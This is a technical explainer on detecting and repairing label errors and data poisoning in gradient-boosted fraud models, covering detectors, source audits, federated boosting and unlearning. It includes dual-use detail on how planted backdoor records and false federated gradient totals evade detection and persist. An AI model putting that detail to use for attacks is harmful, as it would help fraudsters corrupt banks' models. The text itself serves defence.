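| Dataset | No cleaning | Removal | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.9% | 86.0% | 86.1% |
| Covertype | 76.9% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Breast Cancer | 90.4% | 93.0% | 91.3% |

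On Covertype, about 58% of the examples that AUM flagged in its first pass were mislabelled, so removing them made the labels cleaner. The model still got worse, and its average F1 score fell by more than its accuracy, which suggests that performance dropped most on the smaller classes. The gain on Breast Cancer is weak evidence, because the dataset has only 569 rows and each experiment ran once.

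Xiao, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Robust and Efficient Boosting Method using the Conditional Risk*, avoid the choice between keeping and reversing a label. They estimate the probability $\gamma$ that each recorded label $y$ is right and train on both possibilities, with the loss

$$\gamma\,e^{-yf(x)} + (1-\gamma)\,e^{yf(x)}.$$

At a score of zero, a label with $\gamma = 0.5$ has no effect on the next weak learner, and one with $\gamma = 0.2$ pushes towards the opposite label with 60% of the usual force. A bank can do the same in a GBDT by entering a doubtful transaction twice, once with its recorded label at weight $\gamma$ and once with the opposite label at weight $1-\gamma$. This avoids a hard cut-off but still depends on the estimate of $\gamma$. If the detector gives a rare fraud a value of 0.1, the booster will mostly learn to classify it as legitimate.

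George and colleagues found that filtering usually improved the final model when they chose the cut-off on clean validation data, but gave no improvement when the validation labels had the same faults as the training labels. In the second case, the best validation score most often came from filtering nothing. They point out that anyone who has clean labels could train on them instead of using them only to set a cut-off. This gives a bank another reason to review transactions, because each reviewed transaction becomes a trustworthy training example.

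### Where detection fails

Like the robust losses, these detectors fail when most of the labels in a region are wrong. Suppose the table has 50 similar small frauds, of which 40 are labelled legitimate. A cross-validated model gives them a fraud probability of about 20%, so the 40 wrong labels have a loss of 0.22 each and the ten correct ones 1.61 each. The detector flags the correct labels, and automatic relabelling would make all 50 wrong. Nearest neighbours and confident learning fail in the same way.

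Influence scores can help if the checked examples come from the affected region. Sharchilev and colleagues tested this on hospital records by removing most of the readmitted patients in their forties from the training data, leaving 17 out of 169, while keeping the test data's original mix. For test patients of that age, the remaining readmitted patients were by far the most helpful training examples, and the methods estimated that removing patients of the same age who had not been readmitted would reduce the loss. Similarly, a bank that has confirmed some small frauds could find that small payments labelled "legitimate" harm its predictions for those frauds. The bank would then know which group to review, but not which labels in that group are wrong.

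Poisoned examples with correct labels can also escape detection. If the fraudster's 300 real purchases share an unusual pattern, a cross-validated booster will rightly predict "legitimate" for all of them, so their loss will be low. Influence scores won't flag them either unless the checked set includes frauds with the same pattern. Filters that look for unusual or tightly clustered features don't depend on the label, but had mixed results against malware backdoors. George and colleagues did not study poisoning.

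A detector can also learn the attack from the data it is meant to inspect. Suppose an attacker plants 200 near-identical frauds labelled "legitimate". Five-fold cross-validation puts about 40 of them in each part, so every booster trains on about 160 copies and confidently predicts "legitimate" for the other 40. Leaving out one example at a time is worse, because each booster trains on the other 199. The detector becomes useful only if all 200 are in the same part.

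### Checks on data sources

The bank can check each source of its data by training a booster on everything except the records from one merchant, analyst or partner bank, then measuring the loss on the records it left out. A source with an unusually high loss may have bad labels, or it may simply have different customers, so a high loss is a reason to investigate the source rather than delete it. Splitting the data by month can reveal an attack or a fault that began on a particular date.

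These checks require the table to record where each row came from, who or what assigned its label, and when. With that information, the bank can also do the following.

- **Compare label rates.** If analysts usually confirm 20% of disputes as fraud and one analyst confirms 240 out of 2,000, that is 160 fewer than expected, about nine times the standard deviation. The analyst may have had easier cases, so a second person should review a random sample of them.
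- **Look for repeated rows.** Many near-identical records from a few cards or devices deserve a review even if every label looks right.
- **Compare versions.** The bank can keep a protected copy of each month's data and list every label that has changed since. An employee who relabels closed disputes will appear in that list, however plausible the new labels are.
- **Allow for late reports.** Customers may take weeks to notice a fraud, so a recent payment without a complaint should not yet count as legitimate.
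- **Review some rows that no detector flagged.** A random sample from each source can reveal consistent errors, as long as the reviewers use evidence beyond the features and labels in the table, such as a call to the customer.

George and colleagues likewise suggest using detectors to evaluate the people and rules that assign labels, as well as individual examples. If one rule produced half of the confirmed errors, correcting it also fixes those of its errors that the detectors missed.

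### When to stop cleaning

After the first round of cleaning, the bank can retrain the detector on the cleaned data and run it again. The first pass usually finds the obvious errors, so false alarms make up a growing share of what later passes flag. When Eisenbürger and colleagues repeatedly removed the examples that AUM flagged on Covertype, later passes flagged only a few examples, most of them clean. When they relabelled the flagged examples instead, about half of the examples flagged in each later pass were clean.

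Removing flagged examples until the detector flags nothing is a bad stopping rule. Each round removes examples whose labels differed from the model's predictions, so the next model is less likely to predict anything unusual and may flag other rare examples. The remaining labels would match the model's predictions even if both were wrong. It is safer to rely on evidence from outside the detector.

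1. Before the first pass, set aside a checked validation set and a checked test set, and never clean either with the detector.
2. After each pass, retrain the detector and score all the original examples again, including any that earlier passes removed, so that they can return.
3. Review a random sample of the newly flagged examples and count the real errors.
4. Stop if finding one error takes more reviews than it is worth, for example more than 20.
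5. Stop and undo the last pass if the share of frauds caught in the validation set falls, either overall or in a small group that matters to the bank.
6. Use the test set once, after the last pass.

Suppose the first pass flags 1,500 examples with 400 errors, the second flags 300 new ones with 30 errors, and the third flags 200 with five. Finding one error takes about four reviews in the first pass, ten in the second and 40 in the third. A sample of 60 from the third pass would probably contain only one or two errors, which would suggest that the bank should stop there.

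The bank should then review about 300 random examples from the 8,000 that no pass flagged. If none is mislabeled, the error rate among the 8,000 is probably below 1%. If six are mislabeled, about 160 errors remain, and the bank should check whether the six share a shop, an analyst or a month. If they do, it should review that group by hand, because the detector has missed those errors three times.

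## Continuing or repairing a model whose early data was corrupted

Cleaning a table does not change a model that has already trained on it. The bank still has to decide whether to train that model further, repair it or start again. The right choice depends partly on when the bad data arrived.

### Adding rounds to an existing model

XGBoost and LightGBM both allow a warm start, in which the library loads the old trees, uses their predictions as starting scores for the new data, and fits new trees to the remaining errors. It does not change the old trees, so a wrong leaf value learned from corrupted data stays in the model, and the predictions that use it are right only if later trees cancel the error.

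Under squared error, if the new data is clean and the new trees can separate the affected transactions, each round removes a share $\nu$ of the remaining error, where $\nu$ is the learning rate. After $t$ rounds, a share $(1-\nu)^t$ is left. With a learning rate of 0.1, this is 35% after 10 rounds and 0.5% after 50. A leaf penalty slows the recovery in small leaves. At the same learning rate, XGBoost's default penalty of 1 leaves 42% of the error after 10 rounds if only five clean transactions share the leaf.

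With yes-or-no labels, XGBoost's minimum leaf size can hinder the repair. Suppose planted records have led the model to assign every transaction at one shop a fraud probability of 0.01. Because that prediction is so confident, a new tree needs 102 of the shop's transactions, by default, to give the shop its own leaf. If only 40 new transactions arrive from the shop in February, all of them frauds, the new trees have to group them with other transactions, which dilutes the correction.

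An error also stays where the new data has no examples. If the January model predicts losses €20 too high at one shop and February's data contains no transactions from that shop, the new trees can't learn to correct the error, however many rounds the bank adds. An error in the starting constant is easier to fix because it affects every transaction, so the new trees can correct it everywhere.

Backdoors are especially likely to survive further training. If an attacker planted frauds of exactly €13.37 labelled "legitimate" in the January data, nearly all the €13.37 payments in February will be legitimate and so fit the planted pattern. Only correctly labelled frauds of that amount would contradict it, and the February data may contain none if the attacker hasn't used the backdoor yet.

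### Streaming data

*Adaptive XGBoost for Evolving Data Streams* (Montiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2020) adapts XGBoost to data that arrives continuously. The method trains new ensemble members on small batches until the ensemble reaches a fixed maximum size, then keeps updating the ensemble on new data. The researchers tested it on streams in which the relationship between features and labels changes over time. A corrupted batch followed by clean ones resembles a relationship that changes and then changes back. The tests are therefore indirect evidence that such a method can recover from accidental corruption, though weaker evidence that it can recover from an attack that plants a rare pattern.

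How an early error fades depends on whether the ensemble keeps its old trees. If it keeps them all, recovery works as in a warm start. If the ensemble has a fixed size and drops its oldest tree to make room for a new one, the error can come back.

Suppose the oldest of 50 trees makes predictions at one shop €20 too high, and each clean batch adds a tree that removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 49 clean batches, the error is €0.11. Then the bad tree drops out, but the 49 corrections remain, so the predictions are €19.89 too low. About nine new trees bring them back to within €1, after which they overshoot by up to €2.70 as the old corrections drop out too. A bank can avoid this by periodically training a fresh model on recent data.

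### Federated training

*Federated XGBoost on Sample-Wise Non-IID Data* (2022) describes a common design for federated boosting. With several banks taking part, each round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current model to every bank.
2. Each bank uses the model's predictions to compute gradients and second derivatives on its own data.
3. It groups these by feature value and sends the totals to the server.
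4. The server merges the totals and builds the next tree from them.

A false total changes the new tree, and every bank computes its next gradients from that tree's predictions. The false total therefore affects all later trees, including their splits.

Suppose ten banks each have 20 transactions in the same leaf, 12 of them frauds, and the model starts with a fraud probability of 10%. Each bank's negative gradients add up to 10. The table shows what happens with XGBoost's default settings if nine banks are honest and the tenth changes only its gradient total.

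| What the tenth bank sends | Total for all ten | Fraud probability after the first tree |
|---|---|---|
| Its true total, 10 | 100 | 35% |
| −2, the total if it relabels all its frauds as legitimate | 88 | 31% |
| −20, the lowest total possible if no gradient exceeds 1 in size | 70 | 25% |
| −110 | −20 | 7% |

Lying about gradients can thus do far more damage than lying about labels. The server could reject the −110 if it knew how many transactions the bank had in the leaf, but this check works only for bounded gradients. *Federated Boosted Decision Trees with Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that gradients can be unbounded when the model predicts a number, unless the system clips them.

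Privacy protection can also prevent the check. *FederBoost* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals the sum of all the banks' numbers but not the individual ones, so the server cannot tell who sent −110. *FederBoost* assumes that participants may spy on one another but want a good model, and it does not analyze poisoning.

If the tenth bank lies only once, the other nine will have larger gradients in the next round and gradually correct the error, as in a warm start, but if it lies in every round, it can keep cancelling their corrections.

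In a second design, the banks exchange whole trees. Flower's *Federated XGBoost with bagging aggregation* (2023) explains how this works in Flower, a software framework for federated learning. The server sends the current ensemble to selected participants, and each adds trees fitted to its own data. The server then merges the new trees and sends out the result in the next round. A false tree from one participant therefore becomes part of the ensemble that the others build on. The server can at least inspect each tree for extreme leaf values before merging it.

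*Gradient-less Federated Gradient Boosting Trees with Learnable Learning Rates* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) removes the dependence between participants' trees. Each participant first builds a complete ensemble on its own data, and these trees never change. The participants then jointly train a small neural network that sets each tree's weight. A false tree cannot alter anyone else's trees, and the network may learn to give it little or no weight. However, a dishonest participant can still send false updates for the network.

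Tests of attacks on federated XGBoost have mostly used flipped labels. In *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack*, Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues (2024) trained it for ten rounds on 60,000 images of digits, using Flower's tree-sharing design. They varied both the share of dishonest participants and the share of labels each one flipped, and found that XGBoost responded much like a random forest. Dividing the data among more participants lowered accuracy even without an attack, from 92% with 10 participants to 81% with 100. The flips were present in every round, so the experiment cannot separate early damage from late damage.

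In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) varied when the attacks took place. Across eight kinds of model, including XGBoost, flipping labels only in the middle of training generally had little effect, while flipping them at the end or throughout did more harm, as one would expect if models recover during later clean rounds. None of these three cases limits the flips to the first rounds. They also tested false model updates, but left out XGBoost because it has no learned weights to alter. How much damage one bank's false gradients or trees can do in the opening rounds therefore remains largely untested.

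### Retraining or cutting back

Once the bank has found the bad examples, the most reliable repair is to correct or remove them and retrain from the beginning. The bank should also recompute everything else that depended on the old data, such as the starting constant, category encodings and the chosen number of rounds. Any remaining damage then comes from errors the cleaning missed.

Retraining is often fast. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that LightGBM, using one processor thread, took less than two seconds to train 100 rounds on 105,000 credit records, and three and a half minutes on 5.5 million rows of physics data.

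Cutting the ensemble back saves some of this work if the bad data arrived after training began. Suppose a model has 100 trees from January, 50 from February and 50 from March, and the February data was bad. The bank keeps the first 100 trees, discards the other 100, and repeats the February and March training with corrected data. It has to discard the March trees even though their data was clean, because they were fitted to the errors that the February trees left.

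Cutting the model back to its January trees and retraining the later months on clean data removes all effect of the bad data, provided the January trees never used it. The bank can check this by rerunning the whole monthly schedule on clean data with the same random seeds, which should produce the same model. This repair requires records of which data was used to build each tree. If the January data was bad, there are no clean trees to keep, and the bank has to retrain the whole model.

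### Why deleting only the first trees fails

Deleting the bad trees and keeping the good ones that follow fails, as the earlier example of ten €0 losses, one mistyped as €100, shows. Boosting started by predicting €10 for every transaction. The first tree added €10 to five predictions and subtracted €10 from the rest. The second added €80 for the mistyped transaction and subtracted €20 for the other four in its group.

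| Model | Mistyped transaction | Its four companions | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | €100 | €0 | €0 |
| Without the first tree | €90 | −€10 | €10 |
| Without the second tree | €20 | €20 | €0 |
| Ten more rounds on the corrected target, learning rate 0.1 | €35 | €0 | €0 |
| Leaf values refitted to the corrected target | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Retrained on the corrected target | €0 | €0 | €0 |

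Deleting the first tree makes nine correct predictions wrong and barely improves the tenth. The second tree subtracted €20 from the companions' predictions because the starting constant and the first tree together had made them €20 too high. Without the first tree, that correction is too large.

The same problem arises if a server using Flower's design deletes a dishonest bank's trees, because the other banks' later trees already compensate for them. In Ma and colleagues' design, the other banks' trees would remain valid, and only the network that weights them would need retraining.

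### Refitting the leaf values

A repair that requires less computation keeps all the splits and recalculates the leaf values on clean data. Sharchilev and colleagues developed this procedure, LeafRefit, to estimate the effect of removing one example, but it also works for a group of examples.

1. Correct or remove the bad examples, and recompute the starting constant.
2. Sort the remaining examples into the leaves of the first tree, using its existing splits.
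3. Calculate their gradients at the current predictions, and give each leaf its new value.
4. Update the predictions and move on to the next tree.

The order of repair matters because each tree's gradients depend on the repaired trees before it. A repair takes one pass through the data per tree and skips the search for splits, which is often the slowest part of training.

Refitting the leaves keeps the old splits, some of which may exist only to isolate bad examples. This worked perfectly in the ten-target example because the right answer needed no splits. On real data, the splits that fit the errors are wasted, so the model may be less accurate than a retrained one. The earlier tests showed that LeafRefit can approximate retraining poorly when removing even one example would change a split, and removing hundreds makes such changes more likely.

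A leaf that isolated planted records may also have few or no clean examples after the repair. If it has none, its value should be zero. If it has three clean €13.37 payments, all legitimate, it will still lower the fraud probability for that amount, though a leaf penalty will limit the effect.

XGBoost can refit a model if the user sets `process_type` to `update` and chooses the `refresh` updater. LightGBM has a `refit` function, but by default each new leaf value is 90% the old value and 10% the recalculated one. For a repair, the bank should set `decay_rate` to 0 so that the old values carry no weight. Both methods also accept new data, which helps if the original table no longer exists.

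### Deleting examples in place

Unlearning removes the effect of chosen examples from a trained model without retraining all of it. Lin and colleagues developed a method for GBDT that can change the splits as well as the leaf values. During training, it stores the totals of the gradients and second derivatives for every leaf and every candidate split. To delete examples, it then goes through the trees in order.

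1. Subtract the deleted examples' contributions from the stored totals.
2. Starting at the top of the tree, check whether each split is still among the best 10% of the candidates.
3. If it is, keep it. Otherwise, regrow the part of the tree below that point on the remaining data.
4. Update the leaf values.
5. Pass the changed predictions on to the next tree.

To save time, the method updates gradients only when it regrows part of a tree, and only for examples in leaves that changed, so the result approximates a clean retrain. The method can also add examples by the reverse process, without adding trees. A bank could correct a mislabeled transaction by deleting it and adding it back with the right label.

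Deletion is fast for a few examples, but its advantage over retraining shrinks as their number grows. On the 5.5 million physics rows, deleting one example took 3.4 seconds and deleting 1% took 81 seconds, compared with 211 seconds to retrain with LightGBM. On a census table of 36,139 rows, deleting 1% took 0.38 seconds and retraining took 0.52, so the bank would save almost no time. Storing the totals also takes memory. The method allocated 24 gigabytes on the physics data, compared with 4 for LightGBM.

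Lin and colleagues tested whether deletion removes a backdoor. They trained a model on clean data, added examples with a planted pattern and a chosen label, and then deleted those examples. The table shows how often the model assigned the attacker's label to test examples with the pattern.

| Dataset | Clean model | After adding the backdoor | After deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits | 8.9% | 100% | 9.7% |
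| Pendigits | 4.0% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Letter | 1.4% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Covertype | 47.8% | 100% | 51.7% |

Deletion removed most of the backdoor, although the rate stayed slightly above the clean model's on all four datasets. The test is easier than the bank's problem in two ways. The trees first grew on clean data, so the method only had to undo a later addition, whereas planted records in the bank's original table would have influenced the splits from the start. The researchers also knew exactly which examples to delete. If a detector finds only 150 of 200 planted records, the other 50 may be enough to keep the backdoor working.

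Earlier unlearning methods had larger drawbacks. Lin and colleagues compared their method with DeltaBoost, a 2023 method that trains each tree on a separate part of the data so that the trees depend less on one another. DeltaBoost had an error of 28% on Covertype, compared with 17% for the newer method, and a bank would have to choose DeltaBoost before training its model. Another 2023 method took 251 seconds to delete 1% of the physics data, longer than the 176 seconds it needed to train the model.

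Zhang, Li and colleagues' *SecureCut* (2023) addresses unlearning in federated models where participants hold different columns about the same customers. It aims to delete either examples or whole features, which would be useful if one participant's column was corrupt. *FUTURE* (2025) addresses unlearning in tree ensembles more generally.

Lin and colleagues warn that the ability to add or delete chosen data creates new security risks. A fraudster who could have genuine fraud records unlearned would weaken the model without planting any data, so deletions need the same review as label changes.

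### Checking a repair against a clean retrain

A repaired model can be as accurate as a retrained one and still make different predictions. When Lin and colleagues deleted 0.1% of the examples from Covertype, the error stayed at about 17%, but 3.7% of the repaired model's test predictions differed from those of a model retrained from scratch without the deleted examples. Deleting a single example produced a similar difference, 3.8%, so most of it probably came from the method's approximations or from chance in training. Interpreting such a figure requires knowing how often two cleanly retrained models disagree with each other.

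1. Retrain on the corrected data with the original settings, using at least five random seeds.
2. Measure how often these clean models disagree with one another on checked test transactions.
3. Measure how often the repaired model disagrees with each of them.
4. Repeat both measurements within the affected shops, months or types of transaction.
5. If the damage included a backdoor, add the pattern to known frauds and compare how many each model misses.

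If the clean models disagree with each other on 1% of all transactions and the repaired model disagrees with them on 1.2%, the repair looks good overall. But if the clean models disagree with each other on only 2% of transactions at the affected shop and the repaired model disagrees with them on 15%, the repair has failed on the predictions it was meant to fix.

The first step already produces clean models, so a bank making a single repair should use one of them. The comparison is more useful for a bank that deletes a few records every week. That bank can test its method against a full retrain every few months and rely on the method in between. If the original data is gone, a bank can check a repair only on groups it has trustworthy examples of. In that case, training a new model on recent clean data is probably safer, if there is enough of it.
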